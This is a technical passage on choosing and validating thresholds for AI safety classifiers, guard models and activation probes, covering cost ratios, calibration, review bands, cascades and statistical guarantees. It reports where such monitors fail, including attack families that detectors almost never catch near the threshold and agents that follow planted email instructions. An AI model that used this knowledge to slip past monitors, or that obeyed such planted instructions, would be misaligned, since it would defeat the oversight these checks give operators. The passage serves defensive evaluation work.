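Weighted error rates hide a ratio in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind built detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. The team chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks.

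These weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to rates, and if only 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one miss changes the miss rate 999 times as much as one false alarm changes the false-positive rate. The weights therefore treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. (A third weight, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, can't have affected the threshold, because the validation data included no such questions.)

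The cost formula can also be used to compare classifiers. Hu uses it to find which moderator has the lowest cost at different base rates and cost ratios, and concludes that OLMo-2-7B is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful. But at 5%, if a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, OLMo's errors are equivalent to 0.12 false alarms per item, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing. Hu compares the models at their default thresholds, and a higher threshold might make several of them better than flagging nothing.

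### Choosing without an agreed price

The cost rule needs only a rough ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, not a price for either. People may object that there is no accepted way to weigh one against the other, since a miss could contribute to a death while a false alarm usually just annoys someone. But the ratio doesn't have to be precise. In the example, each threshold has the lowest cost over a wide range of ratios.

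| Lowest score flagged | Cheapest if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|
| None | fewer than 1.4 false alarms |
| 0.999 | 1.4 to 45 |
| 0.957 | 45 to 200 |
| 0.833 | 200 to 666 |
| 0.60 | 666 to about 4,000 |
| 0.20 | about 4,000 to 90,000 |
| 0.011 | more than about 90,000 |

Comparing neighbouring thresholds shows where one range ends and the next begins. Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.957 catches 201 more unsafe responses a day and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 45 for each additional catch. Two managers who put the ratio at 60 and 150 can therefore agree on 0.957 without settling their difference. If they put it at 100 and 500, they need to discuss whether catching one more unsafe response is worth 200 false alarms.

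Any threshold the operator picks falls in one of these ranges, so declining to choose a ratio doesn't avoid the problem. For help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, the ratio might be so high that the rule flags everything. The operator can then reduce the harm from each false alarm, for example by sending flagged responses to a second check instead of refusing them.

Researchers can also judge a classifier over a range of cost ratios. Net benefit, a measure from medicine, divides the number of false alarms by the cost ratio and subtracts the result from the number of cases caught. At a ratio of 50, it is about 700 a day for the 0.957 threshold and 679 for 0.999. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over many ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adapts the Brier score and log loss, two standard measures of probability forecasts,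 so that they average only over ratios the user considers plausible. The ordinary versions also include implausible ratios, and this can change which classifier scores best.

### Checking whether scores are probabilities

The cost rule compares a probability with a cut-off, so it needs calibrated scores. To check calibration, an evaluator sorts labelled responses into bins by score and finds the share of unsafe responses in each bin. Plotting these shares against each bin's average score gives a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if the scores are calibrated.

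Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. For guard models, researchers usually calculate it from confidence, the probability the model gives to the label it chose, which is at least 50% when there are two labels. For each bin, they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in the bin. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 600 items but right on 85% of them, and 70% confident on 400 items but right on 65%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

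Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. The evaluator converts each score s to log-odds, ln[s / (1 − s)], divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled data. With a T of 6.2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. A score of 0.5 stays the same and so does the order of the scores, so temperature scaling doesn't change any decisions at the default threshold of 0.5.

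Hu measured false positives, false negatives and expected calibration error (ECE) for six general-purpose models and four guard models, and applied temperature scaling to the general-purpose models. The results for the guard models exclude one of the seven benchmarks, the one on everyday morality.

| Moderator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8 | 11.8 |
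| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 | – |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 | – |

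The guard models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but two missed over a third of the harmful items. Aegis and WildGuard, which had the best calibration, were trained on data that overlapped with part of the test.

A well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful items. OLMo has one of the lowest calibration errors among the general-purpose models but misses more harmful items than any other moderator in the table. An average calibration error can also hide a large difference between the two classes. Llama's expected calibration error is 3 points on harmful items, which it nearly always flags, but 73 points on benign ones.

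Temperature scaling can't correct a general lean towards one answer, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. This probably explains why Llama's ECE is still 11.8 points after scaling. An evaluator can correct the lean by also adding a constant to the log-odds, which changes the decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

A model's lean toward misses or false alarms can depend on details of the prompt. In Hu's main experiment, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in one benchmark to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The lean reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Hu tested this way. An operator who edits a classifier's prompt should therefore set the threshold again.

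*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported overconfidence in guard models, after testing nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for responses, and several models were over 90% confident in most of their answers. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 points on responses from Qwen and 39.4 on those from Zephyr. Some of that difference may be chance, but an operator who starts monitoring a different model has reason to check the calibration again.

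### Carrying a score to a new base rate

Scores calibrated on one mix of items are wrong for another. In the example, 201 of the 210 test responses that score 0.957 are unsafe, so the score is calibrated on the balanced set. In the traffic, only 2.2% of responses with that score are unsafe. An operator who applied the 2% cut-off directly to these scores would flag every response that scores 0.20 or higher. The daily cost would be 100,400, nearly seven times the cost at the right threshold and twice the cost of flagging nothing.

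The correction multiplies the odds by the change in the base rate's own odds. If p is the base rate for which the score is calibrated and p′ is the new one:

new odds = old odds × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A score of 0.90 on the balanced set means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 on the balanced set and 1 to 999 on the traffic, so the same score on the traffic means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The reverse calculation converts a probability cut-off for the traffic into a score cut-off on the balanced scale. A probability of 2% on the traffic means odds of 1 to 49, and multiplying by 999 gives about 20 to 1, or a score of about 0.95.

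The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, meaning that safe and unsafe responses each have the same distribution of scores in the traffic as in the test. A new jailbreak or easier safe traffic would make both the rescaled probabilities and a forecast of precision wrong.

Choosing the cut-off this way also requires a reasonable estimate of the base rate. If only 1 response in 2,000 were unsafe, the cut-off for a cost ratio of 50 would rise from about 0.95 to 0.976, and the operator should flag only the responses that score 0.999.

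Calibration at the top of the scale matters most. On the operator's traffic, balanced scores of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to probabilities of 0.9%, 9% and 50%. ECE with the usual ten bins puts all three in one bin, so a classifier could have an excellent ECE on a balanced set and be badly wrong about which responses pass a 2% cut-off. Many guard models give most of their answers in this region. An evaluator should divide the top bin much more finely, which takes many more labelled responses, especially safe ones with high scores.

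### Separate thresholds for separate harms

One threshold is rarely best for every kind of harm, because some misses are worse than others and the harms have different base rates. Suppose missing a response that helps with weapons is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and missing harassment is as bad as 10. Minimizing the expected harm from errors then means flagging a response if it has at least about a 0.1% chance of containing weapons help or a 9% chance of containing harassment.

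On balanced scores, the two cut-offs may be quite different from these. If weapons help occurs in 1 response in 100,000 and harassment in 1 in 1,000, both cut-offs are 0.99, because missing weapons help is 100 times as bad as missing harassment but weapons help is also 100 times as rare.

Separate scores also help when operators have different policies. FanarGuard rates each response from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and on fit with Arab cultural norms. In one of its examples, a user asks whether eating frog meat is acceptable, and the model replies that it is generally safe and considered a delicacy. The reply is harmless but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Fatehkia and colleagues leave both thresholds adjustable, so an operator elsewhere could keep the harmlessness threshold and relax the cultural one.

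Each extra category gives a safe response another chance of being flagged. With ten categories, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, a system would flag about 9.6% of safe responses if the false alarms were independent. The figure could range from 1%, if every category flagged the same safe responses, to 10%, if no two categories flagged the same one. The operator should therefore check the overall false-positive rate as well as the rate for each category.

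### A middle band for human review

With two thresholds, an operator can allow low-scoring responses, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to a person. The same reasoning about costs gives both cut-offs. Let R be the cost of a review and B the cost of wrongly blocking a response, and suppose the reviewer always decides correctly. Allowing a response costs q·M on average, reviewing it costs R, and blocking it costs (1 − q)·B. So:

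review rather than allow if q > R / M

block rather than review if q > 1 − R / B

Suppose a wrong block costs 1, a miss 50 and a review 0.2. The operator should review responses that have a 0.4% to 80% chance of being unsafe and block those above 80%. On the example traffic, only 41% of the responses that score 0.999 are unsafe, so the operator should block nothing and review everything that scores 0.833 or more. The daily cost falls from 14,990 to 6,686, but reviewers must read 20,930 responses a day, which takes about 350 hours at a minute each. The cost estimate leaves out the delay to users waiting for an answer.

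Many systems send human reviewers the items with scores nearest to 0.5, where the classifier is least confident. This works fairly well on a balanced set. When Hu removed the least confident half of the items, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, though OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. On traffic with few unsafe responses, the review band should be much higher. A band covering responses with a 0.4% to 80% chance of being unsafe corresponds to scores from about 0.80 to 0.9997 on the balanced scale. A response that scores 0.5 on that scale has only a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, so reading it would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

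A review band also depends on the classifier giving middling scores to difficult cases. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, annotators marked items that were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful as "sensitive". All three models in the paper's analysis often gave these items scores near 0 or 1. Temperature scaling can pull such scores towards the middle, but it can't separate a sensitive item from a clearly safe one with the same score.

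The reviewer can be a stronger model instead of a person. Kramár and colleagues accepted their probe's decision when its score was very low or very high and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone. A combination with roughly one-fiftieth of Gemini's running cost still had a lower error than Gemini alone. The error bars are wide, so the reduction in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

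### A cheap screen before a stronger classifier

If the first classifier is too weak to block anything by itself, the operator can use a single low threshold and send everything above it to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an intermediate version of its system that worked this way. The first threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, and the second was set so that the stronger classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second, so the pair cost about 43% as much as running the second on all traffic.

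Suppose the operator uses the example classifier as the first stage, with a threshold of 0.20. This stage escalates 990 of the 1,000 unsafe responses and 99,900 of the safe ones. The second classifier, tested alone on a representative sample, has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Multiplying the two stages' rates gives a combined sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but these figures are correct only if the stages err independently.

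| Per day | Independent errors | Errors coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Responses escalated | 100,890 | 100,890 |
| Unsafe responses flagged by both | 940 | 950 |
| Safe responses flagged by both | 100 | 999 |
| Final flags | 1,040 | 1,949 |
| Precision | 90% | 49% |
| Misses | 60 | 50 |

The first stage escalates safe responses that resemble unsafe ones, such as chemistry homework or a crime novel. The stronger second-stage classifier is more likely to flag these than an average safe response. In the worst case, the escalated responses include all 999 of the false alarms the second stage would have raised on the full traffic, so the first stage prevents none of them. But shared errors also slightly reduce misses, because a response that both stages would miss counts only once.

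The refusal rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest that, in practice, the stages largely flag the same traffic. A single strong classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the two-stage system refused 0.036%, although only about a tenth of traffic reached its second stage. If escalation had been unrelated to the second classifier's decisions, the rate should have fallen to about 0.004%. The comparison is rough because the second stage used a newer model than the single classifier, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

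The final version of the system uses a probe as the first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For the escalated exchanges, it combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the stronger classifier's, weighted 0.45. In tests on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the stronger classifier's than did those of a second, smaller language-model classifier. Combining two scores helps most when each contains information that the other lacks.

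The first stage also limits what the whole system can catch. If the operator raised the first-stage threshold to 0.957, only 10,890 responses a day would go to the second stage, but the system's sensitivity could not exceed 90% however good the second classifier was. To choose the two thresholds together, the operator should run both classifiers on the same labelled responses and record the outcome for each, because error rates from separate tests don't show how often the two make the same mistake.

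## Setting the threshold on limited data and testing it on held-out data

Under the cost rule, the example operator flags responses that score 0.957 or more, but this choice depends on very few test responses. Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.957 reduced the operator's costs because only 9 of the 1,000 safe test responses scored 0.957. If 11 had, the extra false alarms would have cost more than the misses avoided by the lower threshold. Another sample of 1,000 safe responses could easily contain 11 with that score, so the operator needs a way of setting thresholds that allows for chance, and separate data to check the result on.

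### Training, threshold-setting and held-out data

The evaluator first divides the labelled data into three sets. The developer trains the classifier on the training set. The evaluator chooses the threshold on the threshold-setting set, often called the calibration set, and uses the held-out set only to measure how the classifier performs at that threshold.

A classifier usually does better on items it was trained on than on new ones. It gives safe training items lower scores than new safe items, so a threshold set on the training items would be too low and would produce more false alarms than intended on new items.

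Making choices on the held-out set also makes the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for a classifier, each with a true false-positive rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 safe responses. If the false alarms are independent, the prompt with the fewest will typically produce about 5. The team would then report a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%.

The choice of random seed can also inflate a detector's reported performance. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reran a published jailbreak detector called MTK with about 50 seeds on each of four language models. The seed in the released configuration had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The paper draws no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds, but seeds picked without looking at their results would almost never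 all rank so high.

The evaluator should therefore write down the target, the rule for choosing the threshold and the planned analysis before looking at the held-out labels. If the evaluator adjusts the threshold after seeing a disappointing result, the held-out set has been used to set the threshold, and the evaluator needs a new held-out set to test it.

Splitting a small dataset leaves few items each for training, choosing a threshold and testing. Cross-validation uses the items more efficiently by changing which ones serve each purpose from round to round. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, used it to test their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. In each of five rounds, they set aside a different fifth of the items, trained on most of the others, chose a threshold on those left over, and then scored the held-out fifth.

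The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which Goehausen and Sousa describe as tight clustering. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, which suggests that few benchmark items score between those thresholds. But F1 on these benchmarks is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic, where even a small share of safe responses scoring in that range would produce many extra flags.

### Keeping related items together

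Test collections often contain several versions of one request, such as paraphrases, translations or copies wrapped in different jailbreak templates. If one version is in the training set and another is in the held-out set, the test partly measures memorization of the request. The evaluator should put all versions of a request, and all turns of a conversation, in the same set.

To check for this kind of leakage, Goehausen and Sousa ran a second analysis that grouped near-copies in the same fold, counting items as near-copies if their five-character sequences overlapped by at least about 80%. The difference between this analysis's F1 and the ordinary split's F1 estimates how much leakage inflated the ordinary result, although the method misses translations and thorough rewording. They still took their headline results from the ordinary split. An evaluator who finds a difference should lead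 with the grouped result.

Related items also provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. If the 1,000 safe responses in the example were 100 sets of ten near-copies, all ten false alarms might come from one set. The evidence would then be one false alarm in 100, which is compatible with any rate from 0.03% to 5.4%.

### Reporting the operating point

For each threshold, the evaluator should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate on held-out data, with the counts behind them and an interval for each. One standard choice is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. For 10 false alarms in 1,000 safe outputs, the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. If the true rate were 1.83%, a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of containing 10 or fewer false alarms, and at 0.48% it would have the same chance of containing 10 or more.

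The last column of the table shows what these intervals mean for precision on the operator's traffic, if sensitivity is 90%.

| False alarms on held-out data | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Precision in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% to 0.37% | 20% to 100% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 5% to 16% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 7% to 10% |
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 7.8% to 8.8% |

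Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here. If the classifier catches 900 of 1,000 unsafe responses, its sensitivity is between 88% and 92%, and varying it across that range changes precision by less than a percentage point.

The evaluator should count flags at the exact threshold the system will use. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined a public classifier meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between AI agents that handle email. The classifier flags a reply that closely resembles text the agent has retrieved. The published code estimated error rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between neighbouring points on the ROC curve, and Xiao found that this distorted the results for all 21 published versions. For one version, the reported false-positive rate was 50%, but a direct count gave 23 in 1,500, or 1.5%.

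Intervals also need to allow for related items. At that threshold, the main version flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from one model, GPT-6 Luna. If the replies were independent, the true rate would be between about 30% and 44%. But the requests came from only 24 templates, so Xiao used a bootstrap that resampled whole templates. This method repeatedly draws 24 templates at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the rate, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval was 22% to 52%, about twice as wide. (Part of the extra width comes from letting the mix of tasks vary.)

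### A limit that holds with 95% confidence

An operator who wants to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% can't simply choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of the safe items in the threshold-setting sample. That sample may happen to contain unusually few high-scoring safe items, so the true rate could be above 1%. Neyman–Pearson methods limit the probability that the true rate exceeds the target.

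Let α be the limit and n the number of safe items in the threshold-setting set. The operator lowers the threshold until it flags m of these items and would flag another if it went any lower. The true rate is above α only if at most m of the n items come from the highest-scoring share α of all safe traffic. The probability of that is:

P(at most m) = Σ C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

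The operator uses the largest m for which this probability is at most 5%. The strictest choice, m = 0, puts the threshold above the score of every safe item in the set and reduces the formula to (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 1% limit, this first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the operator needs at least 299 items to make the promise. A 0.1% limit requires at least 2,995.

| Safe items | False alarms allowed for a 1% limit | Average true rate |
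|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

With only 299 items, the classifier will on average raise a third of the false alarms that the limit permits, and the stricter threshold will miss more unsafe responses. With a larger set, the operator can choose a less strict threshold that still meets the limit.

With 1,000 safe responses, the example operator can allow at most four false alarms. The threshold of 0.957 produces ten, so the operator would have to raise it to 0.999, which produces one but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The operator could instead keep 0.957 and promise a false alarm limit of about 1.7%.

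### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods also control the false-positive rate, but with a weaker guarantee that needs fewer items. For each new response, the operator calculates:

p = (1 + number of stored safe items that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags a response if its p-value is at most α. The p-value reflects how the response ranks against stored safe items, so it isn't the probability that the response is safe.

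The method works because a new safe response should be equally likely to take any place when ranked by score with the n stored safe responses. If n is 1,000, its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. The next table compares three rules for a 1% target, assuming that no two responses have the same score.

| Rule, with 1,000 safe items | False alarms allowed in the set | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
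|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold that flags at most 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Neyman–Pearson, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn to set the threshold. An operator has only one sample, and in nearly half of cases the resulting threshold has a true rate above the target. With 1,000 items, the overshoot is usually small. A conformal threshold for a 1% target can be set with as few as 99 items, but then about one threshold in 20 has a true rate above 3%.

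A guarantee on the average may be enough for an operator who resets the threshold often and cares about the total number of false alarms. A single threshold needs the stronger guarantee if it will stay in place for a year or if a contract limits its false alarm rate to 1%.

### What can break the guarantees

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the stored and new safe items is equally likely. This holds if both are random draws from the same traffic and the classifier doesn't change. The Neyman–Pearson calculation requires the stronger assumption that the draws are independent.

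Collecting whichever safe items are easiest to get can violate these assumptions. *ConformalGuard*, which studies email filters, warns that confirmed legitimate emails may be ones the filter cleared automatically, analysts reviewed or customers vouched for. Automatically cleared emails have low scores by definition, so a threshold set on them would be too low. Reviewed emails tend to have high scores, which would make the threshold too high.

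An operator who knows the size of the mismatch between the stored data and the traffic can bound the false-positive rate, but in practice operators rarely know that size. If no group of safe items differs in frequency by more than ε between the two, the rate is at most α + ε. With a 1% target, a difference of two percentage points could therefore raise the rate to 3%.

Wrong labels can also invalidate the guarantee, because the highest-scoring safe items determine the threshold and are the hardest to label. In the example test set, 20 safe responses score 0.833 or more. If labellers wrongly mark 12 of them as unsafe, only 8 of the 988 responses still labelled safe score that high. All the rules except Neyman–Pearson would then permit a threshold of 0.833, where the true false-positive rate is 2%.

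Unsafe responses mislabeled as "safe" make the threshold too high. The simple 1% rule allows ten false alarms, which is the number the example classifier raises at 0.957. A single high-scoring unsafe response with a "safe" label would count as an eleventh and raise the threshold to 0.999. The guarantee about false alarms would still hold, but the operator would miss 30% of unsafe responses instead of 10%. The formulas for label errors correct measured rates but can't restore a guarantee unless the operator knows how the errors relate to the scores.

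### The ConformalGuard comparison

*ConformalGuard* compared ways of setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on public collections of email. One classifier was BERT, a small language model fine-tuned to detect phishing. The other two were general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, prompted to estimate the probability of phishing. The ordinary method chose thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal method used a separate set of 2,000. Both were tested on the same set, which contained 3,911 legitimate emails.

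| Classifier | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Rescaling the scores before choosing the threshold didn't change the results for the general-purpose models. This was true of both temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores. Neither method can separate emails that share a score, and these models gave thousands of emails only 10 or 11 different scores.

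Chance can't explain Claude's fourfold overshoot of the 1% limit on false alarms. A true rate of 4% would mean about 68 false alarms among the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, whereas the limit allows 17. Tied scores are a more likely cause. If the method found the score at the 99th percentile and flagged everything at or above it, it would also have flagged the many other emails with that score. An operator could have avoided the overshoot without a conformal method by counting the false alarms at each of Claude's 11 scores.

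The conformal threshold for GPT-4o stayed within the limit but missed 44% of unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave so few distinct scores that the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit. In a separate run with some randomness in the model's answers, averaging three answers instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Recall at the conformal threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost no change in the false-positive rate.

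Another option is to break ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's recall from 56.4% to 80.0%, with an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. But the random draw affected 17% of decisions, so the same email could pass one time and not another. A user whose harmless request was blocked could reasonably find that arbitrary.

These results are for email, and most of the unwanted messages were spam rather than phishing. The effect of tied scores should still apply to any guard model that gives only a few distinct scores, including a language model that outputs its confidence in round numbers.

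### The lowest score among known harmful items

Kezins and colleagues set a threshold at the lowest score among 100 known harmful items and described it as a guarantee of no misses on the observed data. Catching all 100 is weaker evidence about new items, because a threshold that misses 3% of harmful items still has about a 5% chance of catching every item in a random sample of 100. By the rule of three, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 30 misses a day on the operator's traffic.

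Such misses occurred with other items in the same study. Kezins and colleagues set the threshold for the BERT classifier at 0.13, the lowest score among the 100 harmful items. They then scored a larger set of known harmful prompts from the same source, and some scored between 0.002 and 0.070.

The rule also caused many more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.48, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful items and flagged 6 of the 100 benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 caught the other 14 harmful items but raised the number of false alarms to 59.

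An operator who wants to guarantee sensitivity can apply the Neyman–Pearson calculation to the unsafe responses instead. To guarantee at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, the operator needs a threshold at which the classifier misses at most 38 of 1,000 unsafe test responses. The example classifier misses 50 at a threshold of 0.833 and 26 at 0.60, so the operator would have to use 0.60. This would raise the number of flags from 20,930 to 36,938 a day.

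### Testing one threshold on several datasets

A random split makes the held-out set resemble the threshold-setting set, perhaps much more closely than either resembles real traffic. To measure how well a threshold generalizes, the evaluator should apply it unchanged to data from other sources and report the results for each source. Choosing a new threshold for each benchmark gives better figures, but an operator can't do the same with real traffic because it isn't sorted by benchmark.

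Goehausen and Sousa used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, the one that gave the highest F1 while keeping the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. According to their preprint's abstract, they chose it on the held-out folds that also supplied the results, but according to a later passage, they used separate validation data. Their figure for a detector that flags everything implies that about 27% of the items were benign. A 1% false-positive rate is therefore about 33 false alarms in total, which is too few to compare false-positive rates between sources reliably.

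They also trained the detector on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each benchmark. This is a harder test of whether the detector generalizes. The detector did much worse than average on one benchmark, whose prompts involve role-playing.

A threshold can miss its error target on data from a new source. *ConformalGuard* reports that a conformal threshold set for BERT on legitimate emails from Enron had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, against a target of 1%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar problem in tasks such as extracting names from text. Kotte used a related method to set cut-offs for withholding doubtful answers, so that the error rate among the remaining answers would stay below a target. When Kotte applied these cut-offs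 to new datasets on which the models' overall error rate was above the target, the error rate among the remaining answers also exceeded it in 14 of 16 cases.

### False-positive rates on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how thresholds set on curated prompts work on prompts from real users. They used five detectors with each of four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth looks for improbable sequences of words. For each of the 20 combinations, they chose a threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training. They then applied that threshold to 500 prompts from each of two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat.

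The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations on each collection. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. A threshold set on 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but most combinations also exceeded 9%, roughly the highest rate expected from chance alone. MTK's rate was lower when its threshold was set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, so the mismatch between the collections was the main cause of the high rates.

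Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5% but lowered detection. For example, at the old threshold, a linear probe on Llama-2 detected 95% of attacks on average and flagged about 20% of benign ToxicChat prompts. At the new threshold, it detected 71% of attacks and flagged 4% of the benign prompts. Reporting the 95% detection rate as if the false-positive rate were 5% would have greatly overstated the probe's usefulness.

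Averages also hid attacks that the detectors almost never caught. One family of attacks adds an optimized string of text to the end of a harmful request. MTK had a high AUROC (0.942) for these attacks on Llama-2, but it detected only 11.4% of them at the new threshold. Their scores were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection to 100%. A small error in setting the threshold can therefore cause a detector to miss most attacks of one type.

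At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the 12 families, although their average AUROC reached 0.962. These results concern attack prompts, many of which may not produce a harmful response, so they don't measure how well a classifier detects unsafe outputs.

### New templates in the text-similarity study

Xiao's study tested a classifier on the outputs of two models. For each model, it set a threshold using 192 legitimate email replies, allowing at most three false alarms. The chosen thresholds produced none on those replies. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, which used different request templates and source formats, the classifier flagged 15 from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

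The first 192 replies produced no false alarms, which would have put the true rate below about 1.6% if the replies had been independent. But they came from only 24 templates, so the result is compatible with a problem in up to 12% of templates. Bad luck in the choice of templates might therefore explain the result for Luna, but the result for Sol is too large for that explanation. The templates and the source formats changed together, so the study can't show which caused the failure.

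The stricter threshold also made the classifier nearly useless. Nineteen of Luna's replies carried a planted instruction that two later agents followed. The classifier caught 11 of these at its default threshold of 0.5 but only one at the new threshold. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a text or reuse a template, which produces the same close resemblance that the classifier measures, so no threshold can reliably separate these tasks from planted instructions.

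### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the underlying model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with probes that score prompts from a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one version of an open model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases.

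The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of these cases. "Base" models have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" models have.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
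| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of training | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, shown in the first row of the table, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher than these two averages imply because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cases, and a check for an AUROC drop of 0.05 or a value below 0.70 raised no alarm in any of them.

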